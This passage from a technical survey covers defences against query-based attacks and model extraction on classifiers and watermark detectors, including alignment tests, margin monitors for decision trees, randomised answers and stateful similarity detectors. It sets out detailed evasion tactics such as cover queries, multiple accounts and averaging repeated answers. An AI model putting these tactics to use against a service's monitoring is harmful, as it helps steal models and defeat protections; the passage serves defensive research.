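Apart from the two ends, each query on the line shifts the logarithm by $\ln(\sigma_X^2/\sigma_N^2)$, or 2.3 in the example. Tondi and colleagues show that both error probabilities can approach zero when the batch size grows in proportion to $L$, as long as the number of aligned queries keeps growing, however slowly. A single bisection to a fixed precision meets this condition but not the margin monitor's stricter one, which requires growth faster than $\log L$.

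For the smallest eigenvalue they found no usable formula, because its distribution for dependent queries was an unsolved problem. They analysed an idealised test instead, in which the defender already knows which queries are on the line and at what positions. Both error probabilities of this test approach zero with only three aligned queries, provided that

$$N < \exp\!\left[\frac{L-1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_N^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)^{2}\right].$$

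With 400 entries and a variance ratio of 10, the right-hand side is about $10^{35}$, so in theory an attacker could not send enough cover queries to hide three aligned ones. But no defender has the information this test assumes, and Tondi and colleagues use it only as a limit on what eigenvalue tests could achieve. The three practical statistics stop working at 400 queries for signals of that length.

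### Simulated signals and image blocks

Tondi and colleagues tested the statistics on signals generated from their own model. In the hardest case where they report that the tests could detect the attack, the attacker hid three aligned queries, the two ends and the midpoint, among 297 cover queries. The signals had 400 entries and a variance ratio of 10. The attacking queries made up 1% of the batch. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) uses the same share to imitate attacks in real traffic, but the share could be far lower in a large service.

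The determinant alone would not be reliable in this case. According to the formula above, its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.67, and the attack shifts it by 2.3, or 1.4 standard deviations. If false alarms are limited to 1%, the determinant would detect only about 17% of such attacks. The smallest eigenvalue usually did better in the simulations. Longer signals also help. With 10,000 entries, the same attack shifts the determinant's logarithm by more than nine standard deviations.

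The tests depend heavily on low noise. With 80 queries of 100 entries and a signal variance only 1.2 times the noise variance, all three practical statistics did little better than guessing. An attacker could reach this ratio by adding noise to each query, but the noise would also disturb the search. In the earlier watermark example with 10,000 entries, noise at this ratio would typically shift the detector's sum by about 900, far too much for an attacker who needs to control the sum to within 2.

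Real images fit the model less well. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so an image provides less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pixels would. Images also vary in contrast, which makes the determinant of an honest batch hard to predict. Tondi and colleagues cut 1,338 photographs into square blocks and ran real bisections between marked and unmarked blocks, rounding the results to 8 bits. They first removed the 5% of blocks with the least variation, because flat areas such as clear sky produce a tiny determinant even without an attack.

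The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how well each statistic separates honest batches from attacks. It is 0 if the statistic's two distributions are identical and 0.69 if they don't overlap. The table gives the divergence for the smallest eigenvalue, with four attacking queries and four covers in each batch.

| Block size in pixels | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 0.15 |
| 32 by 32 | 0.20 |
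| 64 by 64 | 0.26 |

For comparison, two bell curves of equal width with a divergence of 0.26 have their centres about 1.7 standard deviations apart. A test of which curve a value came from would be wrong about one time in five, which is far too often for a service that bans users after an alarm.

Part of this weakness comes from the small blocks, which Tondi and colleagues chose so that the distributions would overlap visibly. A full photograph from their collection has 48 times as many pixels as the largest block. The divergence rose with block size, so the test should work better on full images, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for them.

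The determinant was less effective on larger batches, with its divergence falling from 0.14 for 12 queries to 0.05 for 24. According to the paper, each of these batches had four cover queries, so the larger ones would have contained more attacking queries and should have been easier to detect. The result makes more sense if each batch had four attacking queries and the rest were covers.

The determinant's divergence stayed at 0.178 when the watermark was ten times as strong, because the test subtracts the watermark's contribution before comparing queries. A margin monitor works less well with faint watermarks, so the alignment test may be better for protecting them.

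### Comparing successive steps

In 2018, Quiring and colleagues listed the alignment test among the watermarking defences that nobody had yet tried on learned classifiers. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced a related test for image classifiers, which compares the steps between successive queries. If $\delta_i = x_i - x_{i-1}$ is the step to query $x_i$, they compute the cosine of the angle between one step and the next:

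$$c_i = \frac{\langle \delta_{i-1}, \delta_i\rangle}{\|\delta_{i-1}\|\,\|\delta_i\|}.$$

A cosine of $+1$ or $-1$ between successive steps means that the three queries they connect lie on one line. The bisection traced earlier began with queries at positions 50, 25, 37.5, 31.25 and 28.125. The first and second steps go in opposite directions, as do the second and third, so both cosines are $-1$. The third and fourth steps go in the same direction, so their cosine is $+1$.

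Park and colleagues also look for other cosine values, because many attacks use few line searches. They found that HopSkipJump spends about 4% of its queries on searches such as bisection and 96% on estimating gradients. Its random queries around a boundary point produce cosines near $-0.5$, because the random part of the middle query is added in one step and subtracted in the next.

Under Tondi and colleagues' model, honest queries would also have cosines close to $-0.5$, because the model treats them as independent random vectors of similar length. The method can separate honest queries from attack queries only because real photographs vary in contrast and content, which spreads their cosines over a wide range.

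To detect an attack, Park and colleagues collect the last 256 cosines in a histogram and pass it to a small neural network trained on the histograms of known attacks. The network detected at least 99.4% of the sequences from six attacks. It also detected SurFree and QEBA every time, although neither was in its training data. False alarms occurred for 0.03% of ordinary ImageNet photographs sent in random order and 18% of successive film frames.

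Cover queries could defeat this test too. It detected every attack with up to 1.5 cover queries per attacking query, but only about 80% of attacks with two and almost none with ten. Park and colleagues therefore added a filter that reduces each image to a small outline drawing and ignores it unless it resembles one of the previous 100. The filter removed all the cover queries, and detection rose above 99% again.

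Those covers were ordinary photographs unrelated to the image under attack. An attacker could instead use edited copies of that image, which would probably pass through the filter. Tondi and colleagues' statistics don't have this weakness, because they compare all queries in a batch regardless of order.

### Attacks that the test misses

Tondi and colleagues justify their focus on lines by saying that virtually all attacks on watermark detectors perform line searches. This is reasonable for bisection and the attacks built on it, even when line searches make up a small share of the queries. HopSkipJump bisects in runs of about 20 queries, so a batch that contains a run has far more than the three aligned queries the test needs.

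Other attacks leave less evidence. RayS needs about ten queries to measure the distance to the boundary along one direction. ADBA compares two directions with about four queries, two along each. Any two points lie on a line, so two queries along a direction don't indicate a line search unless the batch also contains the original image or another query in the same direction.

Attacks like these may still affect the covariance statistics. Queries that differ only slightly from one image, such as the random queries in HopSkipJump, are nearly parallel as vectors, so they span very little volume even if no three are on a line. SurFree's queries along an arc lie in one plane, and from the fourth query onwards each is a combination of the others. But a defender can't use the statistics to distinguish these attacks from an honest user who uploads several versions of a photograph, so relying on them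 here would mean accepting many more false alarms.

An attacker who chooses queries in advance can avoid placing them on a line or sending near-copies. This rules out bisection, because each midpoint depends on the previous answer. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) describes such an attack, meant to recover the secret transformation behind an image watermark. Its main phase uses $d^2$ queries, where $d$ is the number of values in the internal representation that carries the watermark. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator with $d = 16{,}384$, that is about 268 million queries. The experiment took around 23 hours on five graphics processors. The attacker can send the queries in any order and from any number of accounts, but few services would answer so many.

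An attacker can also escape detection by spreading a bisection over several batches. However, the covariance statistics can link even two queries in the same batch if both come from inside the segment. At positions 0.5 and 0.25, with a variance ratio of 10, the queries have a correlation of 0.76 because both are mixtures of the same two signals, while two honest queries have a correlation of about zero. Later queries in the same bisection are even more alike, so a cautious attacker would send only one per batch.

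With batches of 300, a ten-query bisection takes 3,000 queries. Copying a linear classifier with 10,000 features takes about 200,000 queries without covers and would take 60 million with them. At Google's lowest price in 2016, this would cost about $30,000.

An attacker with many accounts can avoid most of this expense by sending each query of a search from a different account. The defender can respond by testing the traffic of all accounts together, but the three covariance statistics require a batch smaller than the number of entries in a signal. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so a service that receives a million such images a day could test less than four hours of traffic at a time. Checking groups of three has no such limit, but a million queries contain about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ groups, too many to check one by one.

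## A margin monitor tested on decision trees

In 2018, Quiring and colleagues applied the margin monitor to a machine learning model for the first time. They used it to protect decision trees against the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which finds every leaf by bisecting one feature at a time. A tree's boundaries are thresholds on single features, so a monitor can find the distance from a query to a boundary by subtraction. But unlike a watermark detector, a tree has no reliable gap around its thresholds, and much more honest data falls near some thresholds than others. Quiring and colleagues therefore let the margin's width vary.

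### A margin for each leaf

In their 2017 preprint, Quiring and colleagues describe how they set the margin for each leaf from the tree's training data:

1. Select the training examples that fall in the leaf.
2. For each feature, estimate how densely these examples lie along its range. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every example and adds the curves up.
3. Extend the margin from the boundary into the leaf until the density reaches a chosen cut-off.

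In the loan tree from the earlier section, leaf C approves applicants aged 30 or over with an income of at least 50. Suppose the leaf contains five training applicants, with incomes of 60, 65, 70, 80 and 90, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 5. The density is about 0.002 at the boundary and rises to 0.01 at an income of about 54. With a cut-off of 0.01, the margin on this side runs from 50 to about 54.

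Leaf B, on the other side of the boundary, has applicants with incomes of 30, 38, 42, 46 and 48. The density at the boundary is already about 0.03, so leaf B has no margin there. Honest queries rarely fall inside margins set this way, because the margins cover only places where training data are sparse. However, an attacker can query the crowded side of a boundary without adding to the count. A bisection usually places queries on both sides, so the monitor still counts some of them.

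The density estimates use very little data. In the largest tree, about 800 training examples are spread over 89 leaves, or nine per leaf.

### Averaging over the leaves

For each leaf, the monitor counts the queries that arrive and how many of them fall inside the margin. According to the preprint, it computes the share of each leaf's queries that are inside the margin, averages these shares over all leaves, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.3. The 2018 paper instead describes a ratio of queries inside the margin to queries outside it. If 16 of a leaf's 20 queries are inside the margin, the share is 0.8 but the ratio is 4. Both versions report the same results, so the experiments probably used only one of these formulas.

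Quiring and colleagues tested the monitor on five public datasets, ranging in size from Iris, with 150 flowers, to Wine Quality, with 1,599 wines. They used half of each dataset to train the tree and set the margins, then submitted the other half as an honest user's queries. They ran every experiment five times.

They chose the threshold of 0.3 beforehand by cross-validation, which holds back parts of the data in turn for testing. When they submitted the honest queries, the final average never exceeded 0.2. This gap leaves some room for users more unusual than the simulated ones, but also for an attacker who can keep the average just below the threshold.

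The table shows the attack's results without a monitor, with a monitor that blocked the attacker after an alarm, and with the same monitor when the attacker added 40 random cover queries for each attacking query.

| Dataset | Queries, no monitor | Queries before blocking | Leaves recovered | Queries, with covers | Leaves recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 108 | 38 | 9% | 4,412 | 100% |
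| Carseats | 871 | 148 | 20% | 15,156 | 46% |
| College | 2,216 | 244 | 10% | 8,974 | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 4,804 | 846 | 20% | 86,354 | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 9,615 | 978 | 11% | 37,406 | 11% |

With blocking and no covers, the attack recovered at most a fifth of the leaves instead of all of them. On Iris, it recovered 9% of the leaves. The Iris trees had 4.6 leaves on average, so this is less than half a leaf per tree, and in most runs the service must have blocked the attacker before the attack recovered any leaves.

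The alarm came much later in larger trees, but in all five datasets it took between 8 and 14 queries per leaf. This is probably because the monitor averages over leaves. The attack works through the leaves a few at a time, and if untouched leaves count as zero, they keep the average low until the attack has reached enough of them. A monitor that raised an alarm over a single suspicious leaf could react sooner, but honest users would also trigger it more often.

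### Blocking the attacker or giving random answers

Quiring and colleagues also tried having the tree return random decisions after the alarm. The attack recovered no more leaves than with blocking, and it was still running when they stopped it at one million queries.

The attack ran for so long because it searches both halves of a range whenever the midpoint appears to land in a different leaf from both ends. With true answers, this happens only a limited number of times. With random answers, midpoints keep appearing to land in new leaves, so the search keeps splitting. Halving a range 20 times takes about 20 queries if the search follows one half each time, and more than a million if it always follows both.

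Blocking and random answers protected the tree equally well in the experiment. However, a blocked attacker learns at once that the monitor has raised an alarm, and may need only a new account to continue. Random answers can waste the attacker's time and money, although the service has to process the extra queries. They also do more harm after a false alarm, because an honest user would receive wrong predictions without knowing it. For a tree used to decide on loans or medical tests, this seems a good reason to prefer blocking.

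An attacker can also check for random answers by sending the same query twice, since a decision tree always gives the same input the same answer. The service could defeat this check by computing each false answer from the input and a secret key, so that repeated queries get the same answer.

### Why cover queries have to be spread out

The attacker in the last two columns of the table drew each cover query at random from the full range of every feature. The table shows that this attack recovered every leaf on Iris, although Quiring and colleagues write that the attacker still could not extract the whole tree. The 108 attacking queries and their covers total 4,428, almost exactly the reported 4,412, so the attack ran to the end. The preprint also says that the attacker could not extract the whole tree, but the caption of its results table limits this claim to larger datasets.

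On the other four datasets, dividing the total number of queries by 41 gives the number of attacking queries made before the alarm. For Carseats and Orange Juice, the attacker made about two and a half times as many as without covers. For College and Wine Quality, the covers did not help. The alarm came after about 219 and 912 attacking queries, respectively, compared with 244 and 978 without covers.

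Quiring and colleagues give two reasons why good covers are hard to choose. The first is that the attacker doesn't know where the margins are. Random values scatter queries across a feature's whole range, including the regions with few training examples where the margins lie. Some covers therefore land in the margins and add to the count they were meant to dilute.

The second reason is that the monitor averages the share over the leaves. Suppose an attacker has sent 20 queries to each of the loan tree's three leaves, with 16 of each 20 inside the margin, so the share is 0.8 in every leaf. If the attacker then sends 400 covers to the middle of leaf C, the share there falls to 0.04, but the average over the three leaves is still 0.55. Sending 34 covers to each leaf, 102 in total, would bring the average just below 0.3.

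How many leaves the attacker can neglect depends on the formula. With the share, the attacker could leave up to 37% of the leaves at 0.8, as long as cover queries brought all the others close to zero. With the ratio of inside to outside, a single neglected leaf has a value of 4, which alone keeps the average above 0.3 in a tree with 13 leaves or fewer. With either formula, repeating one well-chosen cover query does not help the attacker, because it always lands in the same leaf.

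An attacker must know that a leaf exists before placing covers in it, and finding the leaf takes the kind of query that the monitor counts. Iris was probably easy because its trees have only about five leaves and four features, so random queries reach all the leaves.

### When the attacker knows some of the training data

An attacker who has part of the training data can use those examples as covers. They fall into the leaves in roughly the same proportions as honest queries, and mostly outside the margins, because the defender has placed the margins where such examples are rare. The next table gives the percentage of leaves that the attack recovered before it was blocked, for 5 or 40 covers per attacking query and different amounts of known training data.

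| Dataset | 5 covers, 10% known | 5 covers, 50% known | 40 covers, 10% known | 40 covers, 20% known | 40 covers, 50% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 64 | 94 | 76 | 91 | 100 |
| Carseats | 39 | 89 | 50 | 87 | 100 |
| College | 17 | 32 | 29 | 64 | 100 |
| Orange Juice | 39 | 99 | 46 | 92 | 100 |
| Wine Quality | 33 | 100 | 43 | 91 | 100 |

With half of the training data and 40 covers per attacking query, the attacker extracted every tree in full. Five covers worked nearly as well on every dataset except College. With one cover, the attack recovered at most 30% of the leaves on any dataset, even with half of the data known. A single cover can at best halve the share of queries inside the margin, so that share stays above 0.3 if more than 60% of the attacking queries are inside.

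Knowing only a tenth of the data helped the attacker much less, and sending more covers could not make up for it. A leaf with nine training wines, the average for Wine Quality, has a 39% chance of containing none of the wines in a random tenth of the data. The attacker then has no cover for that leaf, however often they repeat the known examples. With a fifth of the data, that chance falls to 13%. The share of leaves recovered with 40 covers rose from 43% with a tenth of the data to 91% with a fifth. On Iris, a tenth of the data is only seven or eight flowers, and these made worse covers than random values did.

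College fits this explanation less well. Its leaves had 21 training examples on average, but it was the hardest tree to extract. The average may be misleading if a few leaves hold most of the colleges and the rest hold only a handful each.

Covers make the attack more expensive, but not by enough to stop a determined attacker. At 50 cents per thousand queries, extracting the Wine Quality tree would cost about $5 without covers, $29 with five covers per attacking query and $197 with 40.

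The attacker may not need a leak. The honest queries in the experiment came from examples that the tree had never seen, and they kept the average at 0.2 or below. Other data from the same population, such as published measurements of similar wines, should therefore work as covers. If 20% of these covers and all the attacking queries fall inside the margin, more than seven covers per attacking query in each leaf would keep the share below 0.3. But someone with that much suitable data and a way to label it could train a reasonable tree without attacking anyone, so the attack would be useful mainly for getting an exact copy.

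### How much the experiment can tell a defender

The evidence on false alarms is limited. Five repetitions on five datasets gave 25 honest sequences, and none caused an alarm. Even if the sequences were independent, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11%. A service with thousands of users would need a far lower rate.

Quiring and colleagues also report only the final average for each honest sequence, but a monitor in use has to evaluate queries as they arrive. Early on, one or two queries inside the margin can largely determine a leaf's share. For Orange Juice and Wine Quality, the honest sequences had about 535 and 800 queries, fewer than the 846 and 978 that the monitor needed to detect the attack.

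The simulated users were also unusually well behaved, because their queries were a random half of the same dataset. A real loan applicant might innocently run a line search along one feature by trying one income after another to find out how much is enough for approval. Averaging over the leaves gives such a user some protection, since the queries affect only a few leaves, though this protection is weakest in small trees.

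*PRADA* (2018), which proposes a competing detector, criticises the method on similar grounds. It argues that false alarms might be frequent because a legitimate client can explore large parts of the input space. It also argues that the method depends on the simple boundaries of decision trees and does not carry over to high-dimensional inputs or neural networks. Both concerns are reasonable, but *PRADA* did not run the monitor to test them. A later paper, *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020), overstates this criticism by saying that *PRADA* proved the defence ineffective.

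No one seems to have independently replicated the 2018 results, although Quiring and colleagues published their code and data. Quiring's doctoral thesis, *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (2021), repeats the results without adding new tests. It suggests that the defence would also work for support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. One reason for the lack of follow-up may be that tree extraction is a small field. *TrEEStealer* (2026) counts only a few works on it, because most researchers have concentrated on neural networks.

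The attacks have since changed. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) compares the 2016 attack with a newer one, TRA, that also recovers trees exactly. It also discusses attacks that use counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what change would have led to a different decision, such as that a loan would have been approved at an income of 50. Such an explanation can reveal a boundary point in one answer. The attacker then has less need to search near the boundary, so a margin monitor would have fewer queries to count.

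Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) describe a simpler form of the idea for neural networks in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Their defence, Boundary Detection, treats a query as close to the boundary if the network gives its two most likely classes nearly equal probabilities, and it flags accounts that send many such queries. This avoids measuring distances to a curved boundary, but the same difference in probability can correspond to very different distances in different places. Lee and colleagues also point out that an attacker whose queries are near the boundary is probably already close to a successful evasion, so the alarm may come too late.

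Another weakness of both monitors is that they judge one account at a time. In the decision-tree experiment, an attacker could stop shortly before the alarm, keep the list of leaves found so far, and continue from a new account. If each account lasted about as long as the first, three accounts would be enough to extract an Iris tree and ten to extract any of the others, without any cover queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that most deployed defences against extraction still analyse accounts separately.

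*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes a monitor for decision trees that can also look for groups of users working together. It estimates how much a user has learned, by training a tree $T_u$ on all the queries and answers of user $u$ and comparing it with the original tree $T_O$:

$$\text{extraction status} = 100 \times \frac{IG(S, T_u)}{IG(S, T_O)}.$$

Here $IG$ is the information gain, which measures how much a tree reduces uncertainty about the classes in a validation set $S$. The monitor warns the owner when the status passes a threshold. To check a group of users, it trains a tree on their combined queries. With 1,000 users there are about 8 trillion possible groups of five, so the paper gives an algorithm for finding the group that knows the most without testing every combination.

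Cover queries would be much less useful against this monitor, because they do not remove what the attacker has already learned and may add to it. But an honest customer who sends many varied queries would set off the same warning, because those queries also provide enough data to train a good copy. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism* also argues that a decision tree is a poor stand-in when the protected model is much more complex.

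## Random answers and similarity checks as other defences

A margin monitor leaves a classifier's answers unchanged until it raises an alarm. Some other defences give random answers near the boundary from the start to mislead a line search. Others look for queries that resemble earlier ones, whether or not they are near the boundary. Most of this work concerns neural networks, but random answers, like the margin monitor, began with watermark detectors.

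### Random answers near a watermark boundary

*Randomized detection for spread-spectrum watermarking* (Venkatesan and Jakubowski, 2005) proposed a detector that uses secret coin flips to choose several subsets of the signal. It runs a correlation test on each subset and bases its answer on the median result. An attacker who changes one pixel and gets a different answer can't tell whether the pixel or the coin flips caused the difference.

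This protection makes the detector less accurate, a trade-off that El Choubassi and Moulin (2006) analysed in *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness*. In the earlier example with 10,000 entries, the boundary lies 5 standard deviations from typical marked and unmarked signals. If the detector uses a random half of the entries, that distance falls to about 3.5 standard deviations, and the rate of each kind of error rises from three in ten million to two in ten thousand. Taking the median over many subsets recovers much of the lost accuracy but makes the answers more predictable, which helps the attacker.

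Other detectors use the whole signal and give random answers only in a region around the boundary. Suppose this region covers sums from 4,000 to 6,000, with the original threshold at 5,000. Only about 3 in 100,000 honest signals fall inside it, so the random answers rarely affect honest users.

If the probability of a positive answer rises steadily from 0 at one edge of the randomised zone to 1 at the other, the attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. A signal with a sum of 4,900 gets a positive answer 45% of the time, and one with a sum of 5,100 gets it 55% of the time. Repeating a query about 400 times is enough to tell the two apart with 98% reliability. The signals that get a positive answer exactly half the time form the original boundary, so the attacker can search for those. Quiring and colleagues credit El Choubassi and Moulin with showing in 2009 that this surrogate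 boundary, called a p-boundary, defeats randomised detectors.

If the detector instead tosses a fair coin for every query in the region, averaging the answers reveals nothing there. But answers stop varying outside the region, and a query inside it, repeated ten times, has only a 1 in 512 chance of getting the same answer every time. The attacker can therefore locate the region's edge and run the attack there. If the detector is linear, this edge is parallel to the original boundary, so it reveals the same secret pattern.

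*On the combination of randomized thresholds and non-parametric boundaries* (2014) tries to protect the edges by giving them a shape that no fixed set of numbers describes. In tests with two attacks, including the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, combining such a boundary with random answers worked better than the boundary alone. The combination did about as well as random answers alone, and it also stopped the attacker from exploiting the edges.

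El Choubassi and Moulin (2009), in *Joint detection-estimation games*, model the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses test signals that reveal as much as possible about the watermark, and the designer chooses a detection function that reveals as little as possible while keeping detection errors below a fixed limit. They measure what the attacker learns by the Fisher information, which limits how precisely the attacker can estimate the watermark from the detector's answers. The designer can raise the attacker's minimum estimation error, but only as far as the limit on detection errors allows.

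According to Quiring and colleagues, watermarking researchers concluded that randomisation slows an attack but does not prevent it, and turned to monitoring. Randomisation can also help monitoring, because an attacker who has to send each query near the boundary 400 times gives a margin monitor 400 times as many queries to count.

### Random answers to implausible images

In one of their 2018 experiments, Quiring and colleagues gave random answers to implausible-looking images on either side of the boundary. They borrowed the idea from machine learning, where Biggio and colleagues had combined a two-class classifier with a model of normal inputs.

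The defender starts with the marked image and makes many ordinary variations of it, by compressing it, removing noise, or changing its brightness or contrast. For each query $x$, the detector finds the three nearest variations $z$ and computes

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{3D}\sum_{z} \|z - x\|,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance possible between two images. If $d(x)$ is below a threshold, the detector answers truthfully. Otherwise it answers at random.

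The table shows results for the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack on 50 marked images of 128 by 128 pixels. The middle column gives the share of new, honest variations that the detector treated as implausible. Without the defence, the attack removed every watermark.

| Threshold | Honest variations rejected | Watermarks removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.47% | none |
| 0.03 | 2.27% | none |
| 0.12 | 0.14% | none |
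| 0.18 | none | none |
| 0.23 | none | none |
| 0.31 | none | 6% |
| 0.46 | none | 6% |

Thresholds of 0.18 and 0.23 stopped every attack without rejecting any legitimate variation. Finding the edge of the plausible region would also be of little help to an attacker, because the region's shape depends on the image, not the watermark.

These thresholds are very lenient, though. A distance of 0.23 corresponds to a typical difference of almost 60 grey levels per pixel, so the detector gives random answers only to badly distorted images. Many watermark attacks send such images because they search for the boundary by moving in random directions or setting pixels to a constant value. An attack that reached the boundary through natural-looking images would get true answers, and the experiment did not include one.

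The defender also needs the original image to make the variations. A copyright owner has it, but an image-recognition service cannot make variations of photographs it has never seen.

### Noise on uncertain scores

Boundary Defense applies random answers to neural networks. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, assume that a query is near the boundary if the network is not confident in any class. If $F(x)$ is the list of confidences, the service uses

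$$F_{\text{BD}}(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } \max F(x) > \theta,\\ F(x) + V & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $V$ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every class. Users who see only labels get the class with the highest noisy score.

For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Aithal and Li recommend $\theta = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. They argue that noise does little harm because the network is usually wrong about such uncertain images anyway. In their model, if the correct class has confidence $s$, the strongest wrong class has about half of the remaining confidence, so the network is right only if $s > (1-s)/2$, or $s > 1/3$. Real networks don't follow this model exactly, but the noise reduced accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. With $\theta$ above 0.6, the loss was close to 5 points.

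The noise is strong enough to change most of the labels it affects. The largest of 1,000 such noise values is typically about 0.32, which can lift an unrelated class above one with a confidence of 0.25. Even if all other classes start near zero, a class with a confidence of 0.25 keeps the highest score only about a quarter of the time.

The next table gives the success rates of label-only attacks that tried to make ImageNet networks assign a particular wrong class.

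| Attack | No defence | $\theta = 0.1$ | $\theta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, label-only version | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 34% | 0% |

These figures make the defence look stronger than it is. They count any image that ends up in the target class as a success, however large the change. Without a defence, success is almost automatic, because most of these attacks start from an image of that class. With the defence, an image close to the boundary can fail because noise changes its label in the final check. An attacker could avoid this failure by accepting a slightly larger change that raises the confidence above $\theta$. The same measure gives HopSkipJump a 100% success rate against six networks trained to resist altered images, although those networks may have forced it to make much larger changes.

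Low confidence is also different from closeness to the boundary. An image for which two classes tie at 0.45 lies exactly on the boundary, but a threshold of 0.3 leaves its scores unchanged. This may explain why the defence did worse against attacks that accepted any wrong class. In ImageNet tests that limited the size of the change, the score-based attacks Square Attack and SimBA still succeeded on 38% and 96% of images with $\theta = 0.3$. Raising $\theta$ to 0.4 stopped SimBA completely but reduced Square Attack's success rate only to 30%.

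Aithal and Li also gave some attackers up to ten billion queries and let others change their step size, but neither change helped them much. They did not test an attacker who averages repeated answers. Averaging would probably work here, as it did against watermark detectors, because the defence still returns the network's true top class far more often than any other single class.

### Misleading scores with the correct label

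Several recent defences change the scores but never the label, so honest users still get the correct class. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) is designed to mislead attackers who track the gap between the original class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and try to reduce it to zero.

The defence divides the possible values of this lead into intervals and each interval into narrow strips. As the true lead falls, the reported lead falls in every other strip and rises in the strips between. If the intervals have length 1, the strips have width 0.1, and the parameter that separates the two kinds of strip is set to 0.3, an attacker who steadily lowers the true lead from 0.45 to 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15 sees reported leads of 0.165, 0.545, 0.225 and 0.405. The attacker therefore can't tell which changes helped.

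Fu and colleagues designed the irregular pattern after finding a weakness in an earlier defence, AAA, which distorts the lead along a smooth wave. A network with AAA classified 61.7% of images correctly under ordinary attacks, but 41.5% when the attacker adapted to the wave.

Neither defence affects a line search, because the labels switch at exactly the same inputs as before. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks. An attacker who suspects the scores are misleading can ignore them and use the labels, although this usually takes many more queries.

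### Comparing each query with earlier ones

All the defences so far depend on where a query lies. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, instead compare it with the same user's earlier queries. An attacker who wants to alter one image slightly has to send many versions of it, while honest users mostly send unrelated photographs. Their detector goes through these steps:

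1. Convert the new image into a list of 256 numbers, its encoding.
2. Find the 50 nearest encodings among the user's stored queries.
3. Raise an alarm if the average distance to these 50 is below a threshold.
4. After an alarm, ban the account and clear its history.

A small neural network produces the encodings. Plain pixel distance would be too easy to fool, since adding 0.05 to every value of a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it by 2.77 but hardly changes how it looks. Chen and colleagues trained the network on pairs of images. For an image with encoding $e_i$ and an altered copy with encoding $e_p$, and for two unrelated images with encodings $e_j$ and $e_n$, they minimised

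$$\|e_i - e_p\|^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|^2\right).$$

The first term reduces the distance between the two versions of the same image, and the second increases the distance between unrelated images until they are at least $m$ apart.

In tests on small photographs, the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and caused 288 alarms. A label-only version of NES, which estimates gradients, took 325,200 queries and caused 6,377 alarms. Both attacks caused an average of one alarm every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 stored queries for comparison. An attacker would therefore need hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one image. Chen and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade the detector. Among those that still succeeded on most images, the most effective caused 97 alarms per success.

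The detector misses a single line search because it needs 50 neighbours, and a bisection in HopSkipJump takes only about 18 to 26 queries on photographs. The early queries may also not look much alike. The detector catches the attack because HopSkipJump also sends hundreds of random queries around each boundary point. A margin monitor could detect the bisection itself.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training photographs would cause an alarm if one user sent all of them in random order. This rate applies to each query, so banning users after every alarm could still affect many heavy users. More importantly, the rate is based on unrelated photographs, and a fixed camera that sends one frame per second would provide 50 similar neighbours in less than a minute.

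A service that counts queries by account also has to decide how long to remember them. Chen and colleagues estimate that if it keeps them for 100 hours, an attacker with a single account would need more than a year to alter one image without causing an alarm. The encodings are small enough to make this practical. They would take 5.5 gigabytes for a user who sends 1,800 queries per minute, the maximum Google allowed at the time.

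### Fingerprints across all accounts

Blacklight looks for similar queries across the whole service, so an attacker can't escape it by opening new accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, give each image a fingerprint, which they compute as follows:

1. Round every pixel value to one of a few coarse levels, 50 apart on the scale from 0 to 255.
2. Write the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 or 50 values along it, one position at a time.
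3. Combine the contents of each window with a secret number and turn the result into a hash, a scrambled number that reveals nothing about the contents but is always the same for the same window.
4. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags an image if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any single earlier image. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,053 windows of 20 values. If an attacker changes every value by one level out of 255, about 2% of the values cross into a different coarse level. Roughly two thirds of the windows stay the same, so about two thirds of the fingerprint still matches. The attacker can't predict which windows the fingerprint includes without knowing the secret number.

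Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image-recognition tasks. It detected every attack, usually after two to seven queries. The Boundary Attack took longer to detect, with averages between 19 and 48 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test photographs caused a false alarm.

The service rejects flagged queries instead of banning accounts, so an honest user loses only one answer to a false alarm. Rejecting queries works only if Blacklight detects nearly all of an attacker's queries. The table compares Blacklight with the detector by Chen and colleagues on small photographs, for attackers who continue after each alarm.

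| Attack | Queries flagged, Chen and colleagues | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded, Chen and colleagues | Attacks that succeeded, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
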